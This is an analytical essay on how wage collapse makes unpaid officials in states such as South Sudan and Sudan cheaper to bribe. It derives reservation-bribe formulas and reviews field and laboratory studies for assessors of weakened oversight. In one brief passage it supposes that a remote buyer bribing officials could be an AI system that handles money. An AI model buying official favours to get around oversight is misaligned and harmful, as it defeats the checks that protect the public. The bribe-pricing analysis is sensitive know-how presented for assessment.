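# Bribery of unpaid officials as a way around weakened state oversight

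## Unpaid officials and the oversight they still hold

Governments that run short of money often stop paying their officials without dismissing them. An unpaid customs officer still has his stamp, and an unpaid forest inspector still has the form that makes a load of timber legal. The law still requires their signatures, but neither earns a living wage. Officials have *residual oversight* when they keep their legal powers to inspect, license, report or stop something after the state can no longer properly fund them. An official is a *gatekeeper* when his consent, inspection or report stands between an actor and what it wants to do. Whether outsiders can buy such powers matters to anyone who relies on them, such as a foreign importer who accepts a certificate of origin, or an arms-control body that includes a country's border posts in its plans.

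### How public pay collapses

*Wage collapse* is the loss of the real value of public pay. The state can fail to pay wages it owes (*arrears*), inflation can reduce what wages buy at home, devaluation can reduce their value in foreign money and imported goods, or the government can cut the wage itself. These tend to happen together, but an official who is owed arrears has a claim on the state that he may fear losing if he leaves or loses his job, while one whose pay has lost its value to inflation has no back pay to wait for.

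South Sudan is the clearest recent case. Gibb, Dubois and colleagues (2025), in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on South Sudan*, found that many civil servants and members of the security forces had gone unpaid for more than a year. (The Panel investigates breaches of sanctions for the UN Security Council.) This was partly because a damaged pipeline cut the country's oil exports by around 70 per cent in February 2024. But the government still had, in principle, enough money for wages. The monthly salary budget for soldiers and civilians was 53 billion South Sudanese pounds, or $11.8 million at the official rate. Non-oil revenue came to $11–13 million a month, and the government was still exporting a monthly cargo of crude worth around $45 million. It had also built up months of arrears in 2023/24, when it beat its revenue target. Radio Tamazuj's *UN experts expose South Sudan’s budget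 mystery, secret deals* describes the same pattern from a Panel report: the government spent 2.43 trillion pounds against a budget of 1.78 trillion, but confirmed paying less than half the salary budget. So an assessor shouldn't assume that pay will resume when revenue recovers.

Teachers, health workers and doctors typically earn between $10 and $50 a month, according to Radio Tamazuj's *Jonglei civil servants receive first salary after two-year delay*. Emmanuelle Veuillet notes in allAfrica's *South Sudan* (2026) that the 2015 budget covered 465,041 government personnel, over 85 per cent of them in security-related work. If the payroll is still anywhere near that size, $11.8 million a month comes to about $25 a head, which is within the same range.

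In Jonglei State, workers received one month's salary in mid-2026 after what they described as two years without pay. But Abraham Mading, a civil servant who also serves with the state workers' union, told Radio Tamazuj that he was last paid in March 2025, well under two years earlier. He expected to spend most of the money on debts and could not tell which month it was for.

The national situation has changed only a little since then. In August, Atem (2026) reported in *Government begins salary payments for public sector workers* that the government had started paying salaries, beginning with the army. In October an activist, Bol Deng, said that some civil servants were queueing for hours at the designated banks and leaving with nothing, while others got half their salary. Deng, whom Lasuba (2026) quoted in *Civil servants still await salaries despite government payment directive*, put the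 debt at more than five months' pay for some workers and up to two years' for others. These figures are one activist's account rather than a payroll count, but nobody in government seems to dispute the general situation. On 25 November a presidential adviser, Joseph Ngere Paciko, praised civil servants for continuing to work after months and even years without salaries, often spending their own money to do so, as Chang (2026) reported in *‘Three months without pay would bring fire in neighbouring countries’*.

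Salaries were still in arrears at the start of December 2026. The Rio Times' *South Sudan Parties Reject Election Fees* (2026) reports that on 2 December five parties cited prolonged salary delays as a reason to lower the fees for election candidates. A day later, Africanews' *Soudan du Sud : l’opposition menace de boycotter les élections générales* (2026) described civil servants' pay as persistently late.

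The most important fact for oversight in Paciko's remark is that the officials stay. Veuillet has studied why South Sudan's civil servants did not quit during the civil war that began in 2013. For an assessor, this means that the posts are occupied and anyone who needs a signature will find an official there to sign.

In neighbouring Sudan, even the salaries that arrive have collapsed in value. Imad al-Zein, one of the public employees interviewed in Asharq Al-Awsat's *رواتب موظفي السودان تتآكل... ومتأخرات المعلمين تُدفَع بالأقساط* (December 2026), earns 500,000 Sudanese pounds a month. One refill of his cooking-gas cylinder costs 220,000 pounds, or 44 per cent of his salary. The finance ministry told the newspaper that it had provided current salaries on time. It still owes teachers back pay, some of it from before the war that began in April 2023, and has scheduled the last instalment for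 March 2027.

Inflation and devaluation caused most of this damage. The World Food Programme's food basket cost 162 per cent more in October 2026 than a year earlier. On 2 December the Bank of Khartoum sold dollars at about 4,886 pounds, while street traders in the capital asked 12,150. The newspaper values al-Zein's salary at about $43, which is close to its value at the street rate. At the bank's rate it would be about $100, so an assessor who uses that rate will put Sudanese officials' pay at more than twice what it is worth.

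None of this is evidence that al-Zein or his colleagues take bribes. The people Asharq Al-Awsat interviewed got by on remittances from relatives abroad, loans from friends, private lessons and day labour in the fields. The newspaper also cites a journalist's Facebook post saying that some judges have resigned over pay and that a second-grade judge earns 300,000 pounds a month. If the post is accurate, some officials with oversight powers respond to the collapse in wages by leaving, and their jobs are then filled by someone else or left vacant.

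A government may also stop paying some officials while still paying others. Somaliland, which declared independence from Somalia in 1991, stopped paying its civil servants in January 2025 without explanation. More than six weeks after January's wages were due, thousands of employees had still received nothing, according to Somaliland Chronicle's *No Pay, No Explanation* (2025). During that time the government paid its soldiers and police on time and announced an immediate 50 per cent rise for the armed forces, though the outlet could not establish whether the latest payments included it. South Sudan's decision to start with the army in August 2026 reflects the same priority. A national figure for arrears is therefore a poor guide to any single post, since a livestock inspector may be unpaid while the policeman working beside him is paid.

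### What a buyer might want

Somebody who bribes a gatekeeper may want one of several things, such as a permit or a clearance. A permit is standing permission to do something, such as felling trees in a district or importing a class of goods, and it is a document that another official can check later. A clearance lets a single load or person through, and the buyer needs a new one next time.

An inspector can take a bribe to stay away, or to come and leave the container shut. This is hard to spot in an office where staff have gone unpaid. Unions and civil society groups in South Sudan have warned that non-payment already drives absenteeism, so one more absence would not stand out. A briber can also pay an official who has already seen something not to report it. That silence leaves no paper record, and outsiders can't tell it from a failure to notice.

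Bribes also differ in whether the payer had a right to what he got. An *extortive bribe* is a payment that an official demands for something the payer is already entitled to, or for escaping an invented penalty. A *collusive bribe* buys something the payer is not entitled to. Both sides gain, and neither wants to report it.

Gibb and colleagues use neither term, but they describe both practices in South Sudan. Several of their examples fit the extortive kind. Traffic police stop motorists to demand money, public hospitals ask for payment before treating a patient, and police ask for it before investigating a crime. Local authorities in one part of Jonglei demanded 600,000 pounds, about $180, for each boat carrying supplies to the town of Nasir.

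The logging trade in the south of the country fits the collusive kind of bribery. Loggers, some with foreign owners and financiers, negotiate directly with communities, county officials and whichever security force controls the area, then fell the trees and truck the timber out for export. A politician from one of the worst-affected areas told the Panel that "everyone is paying themselves from the forest". The ministry in charge of forests had a budget of about $426,000 for the year, compared with $25.6 million for running the Parliament, and officials acknowledged that monitoring the forests was almost impossible.

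Only collusive bribes let people get around oversight. When a logger pays a county official to ignore an illegal operation, the activity the law was supposed to stop goes ahead. When police extort money from a motorist with valid papers, they rob him, but the rule requiring papers still stands, and drivers without papers gain nothing from the robbery. The harm from extortion can nonetheless be serious, because checkpoint fees raise the price of food in a country where about half the population faces crisis levels of hunger or worse.

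Police who investigate only for a fee are an awkward case in between. Crimes against people who can't pay go uninvestigated, so oversight weakens even though no criminal has bought anything. This differs from collusion because no outsider has paid to choose which crimes the police ignore.

Extortion is also more visible than bribery, because its victims complain. UN humanitarian staff could record the boat fees almost to the dollar, while the Panel found the payments in the logging deals difficult to verify. An assessor who measures corruption by counting complaints will mostly count extortion and may miss the bribes that let a prohibited shipment through.

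### The worry, and how to test it

On paper, the country still has a customs service, a forest law and police with powers of search. Outsiders assume that these work, because from abroad they can see only the statute and the staff list. A distant actor may then be able to bribe officials to stop enforcing the rules at the one post that matters to him, while everyone else goes on relying on them. An office that has visibly closed is less dangerous in this respect, because importers and neighbouring governments know to do their own checks.

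The concern here is a *remote buyer*, one who pays for official favours from outside the country. It might be a company, a smuggling network or possibly an AI system that handles money. The buyers in the Panel's account are people and firms who made their deals locally, and none of the cases from South Sudan, Sudan or Somaliland involves an AI system. The concern about AI systems is an extrapolation from what human buyers have done.

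The sums involved make the worry easy to exaggerate. If $11.8 million covers a month's wages for every soldier and civil servant in South Sudan, a rich outsider could apparently outbid the state for all of them. But that figure is what the state owes its staff for turning up. It isn't the price of a signature, and a signature may not be enough to get the buyer what he wants. Someone judging how far to trust a particular post has to work through five questions:

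1. What would this official accept? His *reservation bribe* is the smallest bribe he would take, given what he risks losing. What he risks is the *post value*, meaning everything that holding the job is worth to him: pay, hoped-for future pay, status, contacts and side income. A man owed two years' wages may have more to lose than his current pay suggests.
2. Who in the office sells? The person at the counter may not be free to make his own bargains, and the official with the legal power may not be the one who controls its use.
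3. How many people does the buyer need? A cheap official is little use to him if several others must also sign, or if any one of a dozen witnesses could report what they saw.
4. Can a buyer abroad make the bargain hold? He can't take a broken promise to court. He may depend on an *intermediary*, a local person such as a customs broker who arranges the deal and vouches for both sides. He is also exposed to *hold-up*, which is a demand for more money from someone whose cooperation has become indispensable after the first payment. An AI system would face these difficulties along with some of its own.
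5. What would protect the post? Paying the arrears is the obvious candidate, but how much it would help depends on the answers to the other four. Regular pay for the man at the counter does little if his superior makes the sale.

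## Estimating the bribe an official would accept

An official's reservation bribe, the smallest he would accept, depends on what his job is worth to him and how likely he is to lose it. Economists usually estimate it with a model that goes back to Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). They argued that a state with some chance of catching corrupt officials can keep them honest by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, because they would lose the extra pay if dismissed.

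Becker and Stigler used their model to find a wage high enough to deter an official from taking bribes. Someone assessing a post in a bankrupt state already roughly knows the wage and can use the same model to estimate the bribe the official would accept.

### The formula

Suppose an official earns a wage w and could earn v outside the government. Someone offers him a bribe b. If he refuses, he has w. If he accepts, there is a probability p that his superiors catch him, in which case he loses both the job and the bribe, pays a fine f and is left with v − f. Otherwise he keeps the wage and the bribe. He accepts if

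(1 − p)(w + b) + p(v − f) > w

Multiplying out the left side gives w − pw + (1 − p)b + pv − pf. The w at the front cancels against the w on the right, which leaves

(1 − p)b > p(w − v + f)

and dividing by 1 − p gives

b > p(w − v + f) / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is his reservation bribe. It is what he loses if his superiors catch him, w − v + f, multiplied by the odds that they do, p/(1 − p). A one-in-ten chance of being caught gives odds of 1/9, and an even chance gives odds of 1, so the same official wants nine times as much for the riskier favour.

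Dismissal costs him more than one month's pay, though. If he expects to keep the job for another N months, w − v becomes N(w − v), and the reservation bribe is

p[N(w − v) + f] / (1 − p)

This assumes he takes a single bribe now and stays honest afterwards, and that he cares as much about his pay in five years as this month. If w includes side income and whatever else the job brings him, N(w − v) measures the post value, which is how much better off he is in the job than out of it.

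Versions of the model differ slightly. *Corruption Lecture*, Olken's teaching notes at MIT, leaves out the fine. *Assessing the Impact of Remuneration on the Levels of Corruption*, Khan's policy paper on Pakistan's civil service, includes it, following the economists Van Rijckeghem and Weder. In that version, the chance of detection also rises in proportion to the number of corrupt acts, so an official who sells ten favours is ten times as likely to lose his job as one who sells one.

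### A port inspector

A hypothetical port inspector expects to stay in his job for five more years (N = 60) and would face a fine of $300. His chance of dismissal is one in ten for a routine favour, such as accepting a false value on a customs form, and one in two for a conspicuous one. The table gives his reservation bribe in four situations.

| Situation | Monthly income in the job | Monthly income outside | Loss if caught | Odds of being caught | Reservation bribe |
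|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pay, routine favour | $400 | $250 | 60 × 150 + 300 = $9,300 | 1/9 | $1,033 |
| Pay has collapsed, routine favour | $40 | $60 | 60 × (−20) + 300 = −$900 | 1/9 | below zero |
| Pay has collapsed, but he has side income of $100, routine favour | $140 | $60 | 60 × 80 + 300 = $5,100 | 1/9 | $567 |
| The same, conspicuous favour | $140 | $60 | $5,100 | 1 | $5,100 |

While the state pays the inspector properly, he wants more than two and a half months' wages for one routine favour. After the collapse his wage is $40, close to the dollar value of the Sudanese employee al-Zein's salary, and he could earn more elsewhere. Losing the job would leave him $1,200 better off over five years, which more than covers the fine. The threat of dismissal therefore doesn't deter him, and he would accept any payment. Closer supervision doesn't help either, because it makes him more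 likely to be dismissed and move to better-paid work.

But an inspector in that position would probably have resigned already. Most of South Sudan's unpaid officials have stayed, so either they have no better work to go to or their jobs bring them something besides the wage. Small changes to the example are enough to make the reservation bribe positive again:

- Outside work may have collapsed too. If the inspector could earn only $20 elsewhere, his reservation bribe would be $167. Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2012), in *The Impact of an Unexpected Wage Cut on Corruption*, make this point about pay cuts in a depressed economy: an official may refrain from corruption because he fears losing his only source of income.
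- He may be able to do the outside work without leaving the job, as the Sudanese employees who give private lessons do. Dismissal then costs him the whole $40 a month, and the figure is $300.
- The state may owe him back pay. Suppose he is owed two years' wages at the old rate, or $9,600, thinks he has an even chance of ever seeing it, and would lose the claim if dismissed. His reservation bribe is then $433.

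Side income has a larger effect. An inspector who collects $100 a month in small payments from traders would lose that too if he were dismissed, so the smallest bribe he would accept for a routine favour rises again to $567. This is still about half of what he would have required when he was paid in full.

For a conspicuous favour, such as releasing a cargo that the police are already looking for, he would want $5,100, more than ten years of his official wage. An investigation would start with whoever was on shift. The true figure is probably higher, because the penalty would be prison rather than a $300 fine. So bribing an unpaid official may be cheap for routine favours but expensive for dangerous ones.

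This holds only if the inspector has something to lose. Without the side income, the back pay or some other reason to stay, he would do the dangerous favour for as little as the routine one, unless the penalty itself is severe. And while $5,100 is a lot by the inspector's standards, a smuggling network could easily afford it. It could also afford the $9,300 he would have wanted for the same favour on full pay.

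The reservation bribe is also only a minimum, and the actual bribe may be much higher. An official who knows how much the buyer stands to gain can ask for a share of it. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell (2001), an offender who would otherwise face a fine of $20,000 pays a bribe of $10,000. The inspector's minimum of $567 is therefore a poor guide to what he would charge an importer whose cargo is worth $1 million.

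### How long he expects to stay, and who is watching

Five years may be too long a horizon for an official whose state is falling apart. If the inspector with side income expects to keep his post for only 16 months, his reservation bribe for a routine favour drops from $567 to $176. Sixteen months is realistic even in a functioning state, since one group of local officials in Gujarat, India, stayed in post for that long on average. An official who needs to feed his family this week may act as though N were even smaller, however long he expects to keep his post.

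Khan reports a calculation by Van Rijckeghem and Weder in which the government would have to pay an official 19 times the private wage to eliminate corruption during most of his career, and 200 times in his last period of employment. Both multiples depend on the size of the bribes they assumed, but the second is higher because an official who is about to leave has no later salary to lose. An assessor should therefore worry about posts that the government has announced it will abolish, and about officials who are preparing to leave the country.

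The p in the formula is just as uncertain. It is the chance that the official loses his job, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody notices the bribe. In India, for example, the constitution requires an official inquiry before the government can dismiss a civil servant, so superiors more often suspend or transfer him. A state that can't pay wages may not be able to pay for inquiries either. If p falls from one in ten to one in fifty, the bribe the inspector would accept falls from $567 to $104.

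Olken also considers the case where officials are less likely to catch each other when more of them are corrupt, and for simplicity sets p equal to the honest share of the population. The inspector with side income would then want $5,100 for a favour if half the staff in his office take bribes, but only $567 if nine-tenths do. Each official who starts taking bribes makes it safer for the next to start, so the office can settle at either extreme, honest or corrupt.

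Olken concludes that a temporary pay rise or crackdown can have permanent effects. By the same reasoning, a year of missed wages could push an office into a state where nearly everyone takes bribes, and it might stay there after pay resumes. The model behind this result is very simple, but the result is still a reason not to treat a post as safe again as soon as salaries arrive.

### Future bribes as a restraint

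In the example, the inspector's side income made him harder to bribe, although that income is itself corrupt. An official who lives off his post has a reason to keep it, even if the state pays him nothing.

Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2013), in *Corruption Dynamics*, studied India's rural employment scheme, which entitles every rural household to up to 100 days of paid work a year. They compared official records with their own survey of households to see how much money had gone missing, and found that local officials were reporting days that nobody had worked and underpaying people who had worked.

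In May 2007 the state of Orissa raised the scheme's daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees, which made each fictitious day of work more valuable. Officials then reported more fictitious work on projects that paid by the day. But about 30 per cent of the projects in the sample paid by the amount of work done, at rates that hadn't changed, so the officials running them could steal no more per unit of work than before. Many of these officials had daily-wage projects coming up, however, and so could expect better opportunities to steal if they kept their jobs.

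Theft on the piece-rate projects fell, in absolute terms and relative to neighbouring Andhra Pradesh. Officials also over-reported fewer days in villages with more daily-wage projects ahead. Niehaus and Sukhtankar call this the "golden goose" effect, because the officials were protecting the source of their future takings. They estimate that theft rose 64 per cent less than it would have if the wage increase had been temporary. They warn that some of their estimates are imprecise and that the figure may not apply in other settings.

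The restraint was only partial. After the wage rise, the government spent $5.03 for every dollar that reached the workers, up from $4.08, though other trends contributed to the increase. The officials in the study were also stealing from a budget rather than selling a favour, as the inspector is. The incentive should be similar, since both lose the job if caught, but the study didn't test bribes for a dangerous favour.

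Niehaus and Sukhtankar put the officials' illicit earnings at between 150 and 1,100 times their wages. At those ratios, the wage hardly affects the value of a post. *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (1997), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Van Rijckeghem and Weder, also notes that in models of this type potential bribes are so much larger than official pay that the level of pay is of secondary importance. An assessor who knows only the payroll could therefore be badly wrong about the smallest bribe an official would accept. Local authorities in South Sudan, for example, demanded $180 for one boat, which is several months' salary for many public workers there.

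This also complicates anti-corruption work. As Niehaus and Sukhtankar point out, any measure that reduces an official's future takings also makes his job less worth keeping. If the port authority stopped the inspector from collecting his $100 a month and changed nothing else, his reservation bribe would fall back below zero. Traders would rightly be glad to stop paying him, but a smuggler could then bribe him for less. To avoid that, the authority would have to replace the lost income with pay or raise the penalty.

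### When a state chooses to underpay

So far the low wage has been an accident of the state's finances. A government might also choose it. Besley and McLaren (1993), in *Taxes and Bribery*, consider a government hiring tax inspectors. It can't observe bribes without costly monitoring, and it can't tell honest applicants from dishonest ones. They compare three wages it could pay:

- The *reservation wage* is what an inspector could earn elsewhere. (This is the v of the formula, and has nothing to do with the reservation bribe.)
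- The *efficiency wage* is high enough to deter bribery.
- The *capitulation wage* is lower than what an inspector could earn elsewhere, so that only the dishonest take the job.

Besley and McLaren work out the conditions under which each of these wages brings in the most tax revenue after administrative costs, and sometimes the capitulation wage does. The efficiency wage can be very expensive. In the one-month version of the formula, without a fine, an official with a one-in-ten chance of losing his job needs an extra $9 in pay for every $1 of bribe he might be offered. A government may therefore raise more by saving on wages and accepting that its inspectors will take bribes.

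That calculation makes some sense for a tax office, where the harm from bribery is mostly lost revenue, but much less for a post that exists to prevent other kinds of harm. If an inspector lets a shipment of weapons through, the harm doesn't appear in the ministry's accounts, so a government that looked only at net revenue would underpay him without noticing the mistake.

A wage collapse differs from a capitulation wage in who holds the jobs. The port inspector joined when the pay was $400, so he or some of his colleagues may well be honest. Under a capitulation wage, the low pay has selected for dishonest officials from the start. But the two become more alike the longer a collapse lasts, as honest officials leave and the government recruits replacements at the new wage. The Sudanese judges who have reportedly resigned over pay may be an early example. An assessor should ask when an official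 was hired as well as what he earns.

It is hard to know whether South Sudan's government is underpaying officials on purpose. It failed to pay wages it could have afforded, perhaps because it decided to let officials use their positions to make a living, or because other people took the money before it could be spent on wages.

### Conscience, violence and patrons

Many officials would refuse a bribe that the formula predicts they would take, and some would refuse any sum. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, allow for this by adding a "dishonesty cost" d, which the official bears when he takes a bribe and gets away with it, and which raises the reservation bribe by d. If the inspector with side income would need $2,000 to overcome his conscience, he wants $2,567 for a routine favour instead of $567.

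Payroll records don't show an official's dishonesty cost, d, but Olken and Pande suggest how it might vary between offices. Where corruption is profitable, people with a low d gain most from holding office, so more of them will seek it. The effect of a given wage today then depends on earlier policies, because they shaped who joined.

Hardship may also change what an official regards as dishonest. Khan describes a rival to the Becker–Stigler model called the *fair wage* hypothesis. It holds that officials have an idea of what they ought to earn and make up any shortfall by working less or taking bribes. Such an official might take small bribes until he can pay his rent and then stop. He would be easy to bribe for a harmless favour but might refuse a dangerous one at any price, because he doesn't need the money that badly.

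The Indian study offers some evidence against the fair wage hypothesis. If officials stole until they had enough, past windfalls should have reduced theft as much as expected future ones did. Niehaus and Sukhtankar found a consistent effect only for expected future windfalls. But the hypothesis could still be true of unpaid clerks, because officials who steal hundreds of times their salary are a poor guide to how such clerks behave.

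Violence can raise or lower the reservation bribe. If a trafficker threatens the inspector's family, refusing becomes dangerous, and he may cooperate for a small bribe or none. But the armed group that controls a port may punish anyone who makes a deal without its permission. That penalty belongs in f alongside the legal fine, and it could be much larger than the fine, for example in a country where security forces take part in the illegal timber trade.

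Loyalty to a patron is harder to put into the formula. An official who owes his post to a politician may refuse a generous offer from the politician's rival and do the politician's friends a favour for nothing. The patron can also protect him from dismissal, which lowers p for deals the patron likes and raises it for others. The reservation bribe for the post therefore depends on who is asking for the favour.

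Finally, the formula assumes the official keeps the whole bribe. If the inspector's superior takes half, the inspector has to ask for $1,133 to keep his $567.

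## What studies of public pay and bribery have found

The reservation bribe formula implies that officials become cheaper to bribe when their pay falls. This is hard to test on real officials because neither side keeps a record of a bribe, so researchers have relied mostly on indirect signs, such as exam marks, hospital bills and the spending of officials' families. Each can have an innocent explanation.

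### Cuts and low pay

The closest thing to a test of how a pay cut affects bribery comes from Romania. On 7 May 2010 the president announced that all public employees would lose 25 per cent of their wages from 1 July, and some of their bonuses. Few people had expected this. The national school-leaving exam, which about 200,000 students take, fell in June, between the announcement and the cut. Borcan and colleagues used it to see whether school staff who were about to lose income took more bribes.

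The exam was already notorious for bribery, because many universities admit students largely on their marks in it. A student could pay through the head teacher, who often knew members of the exam committee from serving on one. The committee would then have the paper marked up or swap it for a correct one. The press called the 2010 exam "the Xeroxed exam" because so many students handed in identical answers. Investigators found that students had paid €350 to pass one written test and €500 to pass the whole exam.

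Private schools served as a comparison because their staff kept their full pay and their students took the same tests in the same rooms. But their head teachers did not sit on exam committees, so they had less access to the people who could change a mark. If the cut led to more bribery, public school results should have improved relative to private school results. The study covered the 19 counties that had both kinds of school, with 824 to 850 schools and about 127,500 students a year from 2007 to 2010. Borcan and colleagues focused on the written Romanian test, which every student takes and whose format had hardly changed.

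Relative to private schools, public schools' average marks rose by 0.27 points on a scale of 1 to 10, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and their pass rate rose by 3.3 percentage points.

Better results may seem an odd consequence of lower pay, since demoralised teachers might be expected to teach worse. But only three weeks of the school year remained when the president made his announcement, which left little time for teaching to change at all. There are several other reasons to suspect bribery:

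- The improvement came from counties where residents reported more unofficial payments in public education. In the other counties it was much smaller and not statistically significant.
- The gains were at marks of 7 and above, which students need for competitive university places. If tired examiners had simply been lenient, more students should have scraped a pass.
- The share of students expelled for cheating in the exam room did not change differently in public and private schools, so slack supervision is an unlikely explanation.
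- Prosecutors had about 150 defendants in connection with the 2010 exam, compared with almost none in earlier years.

Other explanations are possible. The government had dropped one of the other written tests that year and stopped counting the oral ones, so the Romanian test mattered more and students may have worked harder for it. The recession could have encouraged corruption even without the pay cut. The pass rate at private schools also fell in 2010, from 83.9 to 80.4 per cent, while the rate at public schools rose from 91.7 to 94.5. More than half of the change in the gap since 2009 therefore came from the private schools.

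That decline may have had nothing to do with bribery. By a rough estimate, the share of private-school leavers who took the exam rose from 68 to 81 per cent that year, and if the additional candidates were weaker, they would have lowered the average. In a smaller sample, Borcan and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for students' marks from before high school, and their estimate stayed about the same. They accept that they can't rule out every other explanation. The study is good evidence that the announcement increased bribery, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

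Public employees in Ukraine had low pay, though it had not been suddenly cut. In *Public Sector Pay and Corruption*, Gorodnichenko and Peter (2007) used household surveys to compare what public and private employees reported earning with what they spent and owned. Public employees earned 24 to 32 per cent less, with the largest gap among the best paid, but they spent and owned about as much as private employees. Gorodnichenko and Peter infer that public employees had unreported income roughly equal to the pay gap, and they interpret this income as bribes.

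This method can estimate hidden income even when no official admits to taking bribes, but it can't show whether low pay caused the bribery. Borcan and colleagues point out that people may take badly paid public jobs because they expect bribes. Anyone who used the method in Sudan would also have to subtract remittances, loans and money from private lessons before counting the rest as bribes. *Measuring Corruption from Household Income and Consumption Micro-Data* (Sarullo, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2025) has since used household surveys of income and spending to build a measure of public corruption for a wide range of countries.

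### Raising pay

If low pay makes officials corrupt, higher pay should make them more honest. Van Veldhuizen (2012) found in *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials’ Corruptibility* that it can have a large effect in a laboratory. He recruited 76 people in Amsterdam, most of them students, and paired each "official" with a "citizen" for 25 rounds. In each round the citizen could offer the official money. If the official accepted, there was a 0.3 per cent chance that both would be disqualified and lose all their earnings except a €7 fee for turning up. The official then chose between a neutral option and one that favoured the citizen but took 30 cents from a charity.

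Some officials earned the same as the citizen and others earned more. Among officials with experience of the game, the lower-paid accepted 91 per cent of bribes and the higher-paid 38 per cent. Higher pay reduced the share of corrupt choices by 27 percentage points, about half as much as it reduced the acceptance of bribes. The effect on choices was smaller because an official could take the money and still choose the neutral option, which paid him slightly more than the corrupt one.

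In an experiment, the researcher can see every bribe and knows that the two groups differ only in pay. But students playing for pocket money don't need it for rent, have no superior who wants a share, and can't be sent to prison. The instructions avoided words such as "bribe" and "official", so participants may not have thought of themselves as corrupt. The low-paid officials in Amsterdam also earned as much as the people bribing them, which makes them hardly comparable to a customs officer who can't afford cooking gas. Earlier experiments, which van Veldhuizen reviews, had mixed results. One found that pay had no effect, and another that better-paid officials were more corrupt.

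The best-known field study, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang's *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, found that a large pay rise made bribery worse. In July 2010 Ghana doubled the salaries of its police, partly to stop them taking bribes on the roads, and left the pay of other officials unchanged. The study uses lorry drivers' records from before and after the rise. Between 2006 and 2012 a US-funded trade project asked drivers on the road from the Ghanaian port of Tema to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, to write down every stop, including who stopped them, how long it took and what they paid. The data cover 2,147 journeys and more than 47,000 stops.

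Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared the police with Ghanaian customs officers, who had not received the pay rise, and then also with officials in Burkina Faso. Relative to customs officers, the police spent 19 per cent longer at each stop trying to get a bribe. The average bribe rose by 25 to 28 per cent, or about $0.25. The police let drivers go without paying at 19 per cent of stops after the pay rise, compared with 10 per cent before. But they also stopped each lorry more often, so the number of bribes per journey did not change and drivers paid more in total.

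Some of this fits the formula for the reservation bribe. If the least a policeman would accept rose with his salary, from one Ghanaian cedi to two, he would wave through a driver who would pay only one. Payments of one cedi did become less common, and drivers more often paid either nothing or two cedis. But the formula doesn't explain why the police set up more stops and argued for longer, since an official who has become more afraid of losing his job should do less of both.

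Police and customs bribes were already following different trends before the pay rise, so higher pay may not have caused the whole difference in the size of bribes. Customs officers also took smaller bribes after July 2010, which makes the police look worse by comparison. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang got similar results from a shorter period in which the earlier trends matched. They also argue that if police bribes were rising anyway, doubling police pay at least failed to stop the increase.

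A more serious limitation, for someone assessing a border post, is that nearly all the bribes the study measured were extorted, because the project gave forms only to drivers whose papers were in order. The people handing out the forms estimated that only about a third of long-haul lorries met that standard. This excluded the drivers most likely to pay for something they weren't entitled to, so the study can't show whether better-paid police became less willing to ignore a smuggled load.

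A study of Indian customs comes closer to that question. Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin (2021), in *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, describe work by Mishra and colleagues on a 1997 reform that raised customs officials' pay. Tariff evasion did not change, so officials apparently went on taking bribes at the same rate. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues also cite a study of Georgia by Light, who argues that a drastic rise in police pay significantly reduced corruption. But the rise was part of a wider police reform, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction was due to pay.

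### Pay and the risk of getting caught

Ghana doubled police pay without enforcing its anti-corruption laws more strictly, which may be why the policy failed. In the formula, pay deters bribery only if officials risk being caught.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) tested the combination of pay and monitoring in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires. The city had begun a crackdown on corruption in the departments that buy medical supplies, and they used the prices hospitals paid to judge whether officials were accepting inflated bills. According to Borcan and colleagues, the crackdown lowered prices more where staff were better paid, but only under intermediate monitoring. Pay made no significant difference when monitoring was absent or very intense, since unmonitored officials had nothing to fear and heavily monitored ones presumably had enough to fear whatever they earned.

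The study's main weakness is that the city changed the audits but not wages. As van Veldhuizen points out, the test therefore relies on a change in the risk of being caught, and better-paid buyers may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Prices are also an imperfect measure of bribery, since a careless buyer can overpay too.

Van Veldhuizen found something similar in a check on his own experiment, where the effect of pay may have depended on at least some monitoring. This is surprising because a participant with €20 at stake would lose only 6 cents on average from a 0.3 per cent chance of disqualification, which is hardly enough to explain why high-paid officials refused most bribes. Participants may have exaggerated the risk, or the better-paid ones may have felt they had less excuse for taking bribes.

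The most detailed recent evidence is from Hong Kong, which has had a powerful anti-corruption agency since 1974. In *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?*, Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis (2025) followed 90 government departments from 1974 to 2019, using data on 41,540 complaints from the public, 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions. This let them compare departments that faced the same laws and the same agency. They also counted the agency's advisory visits to each department to gauge how many opportunities for corruption its work offered.

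A rise of about 10 per cent in a department's average salary was associated with 2 per cent fewer prosecutions and 10 to 18 per cent fewer convictions one to three years later. The total amount of money in its bribery cases was 4 to 5 per cent lower. These benefits are larger than most field studies have found, but convictions were rare, at about one per department every three years. The figures cover only bribes that somebody reported or the agency discovered, so they would miss a change in well-hidden bribery.

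The link between higher pay and less corruption broke down in the years just before and after Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997. The agency did not become less strict, but Bris and colleagues point to signs that the public feared it might. Once people saw that nothing had changed, the link returned. If this explanation is right, the effect of pay depends on the risk officials believe they face. Officials in a collapsing state may stop worrying about dismissal well before the inspectorate closes, and their pay would then do little to restrain them.

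Romania also allows a rough comparison of pay and enforcement. In 2011 schools installed cameras for the exam, and staff were warned that they could be dismissed. The overall pass rate fell from around 80 per cent to 44 per cent, though the pay cut was still in force. The pay cut had changed the pass rate on one test by 3.3 percentage points. Results for a single test and a whole exam are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that enforcement had a much larger effect than pay.

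### Comparisons between countries

*Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, a 1997 working paper by Van Rijckeghem and Weder, found that developing countries with better-paid civil servants had less corruption. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues report that, in a later version of the paper, paying public employees twice the private wage was associated with a fall of half a point on a corruption scale from 0 to 6. The 1997 paper could not settle whether better-paid officials were less corrupt because they feared losing good jobs or because they were satisfied with a fair wage.

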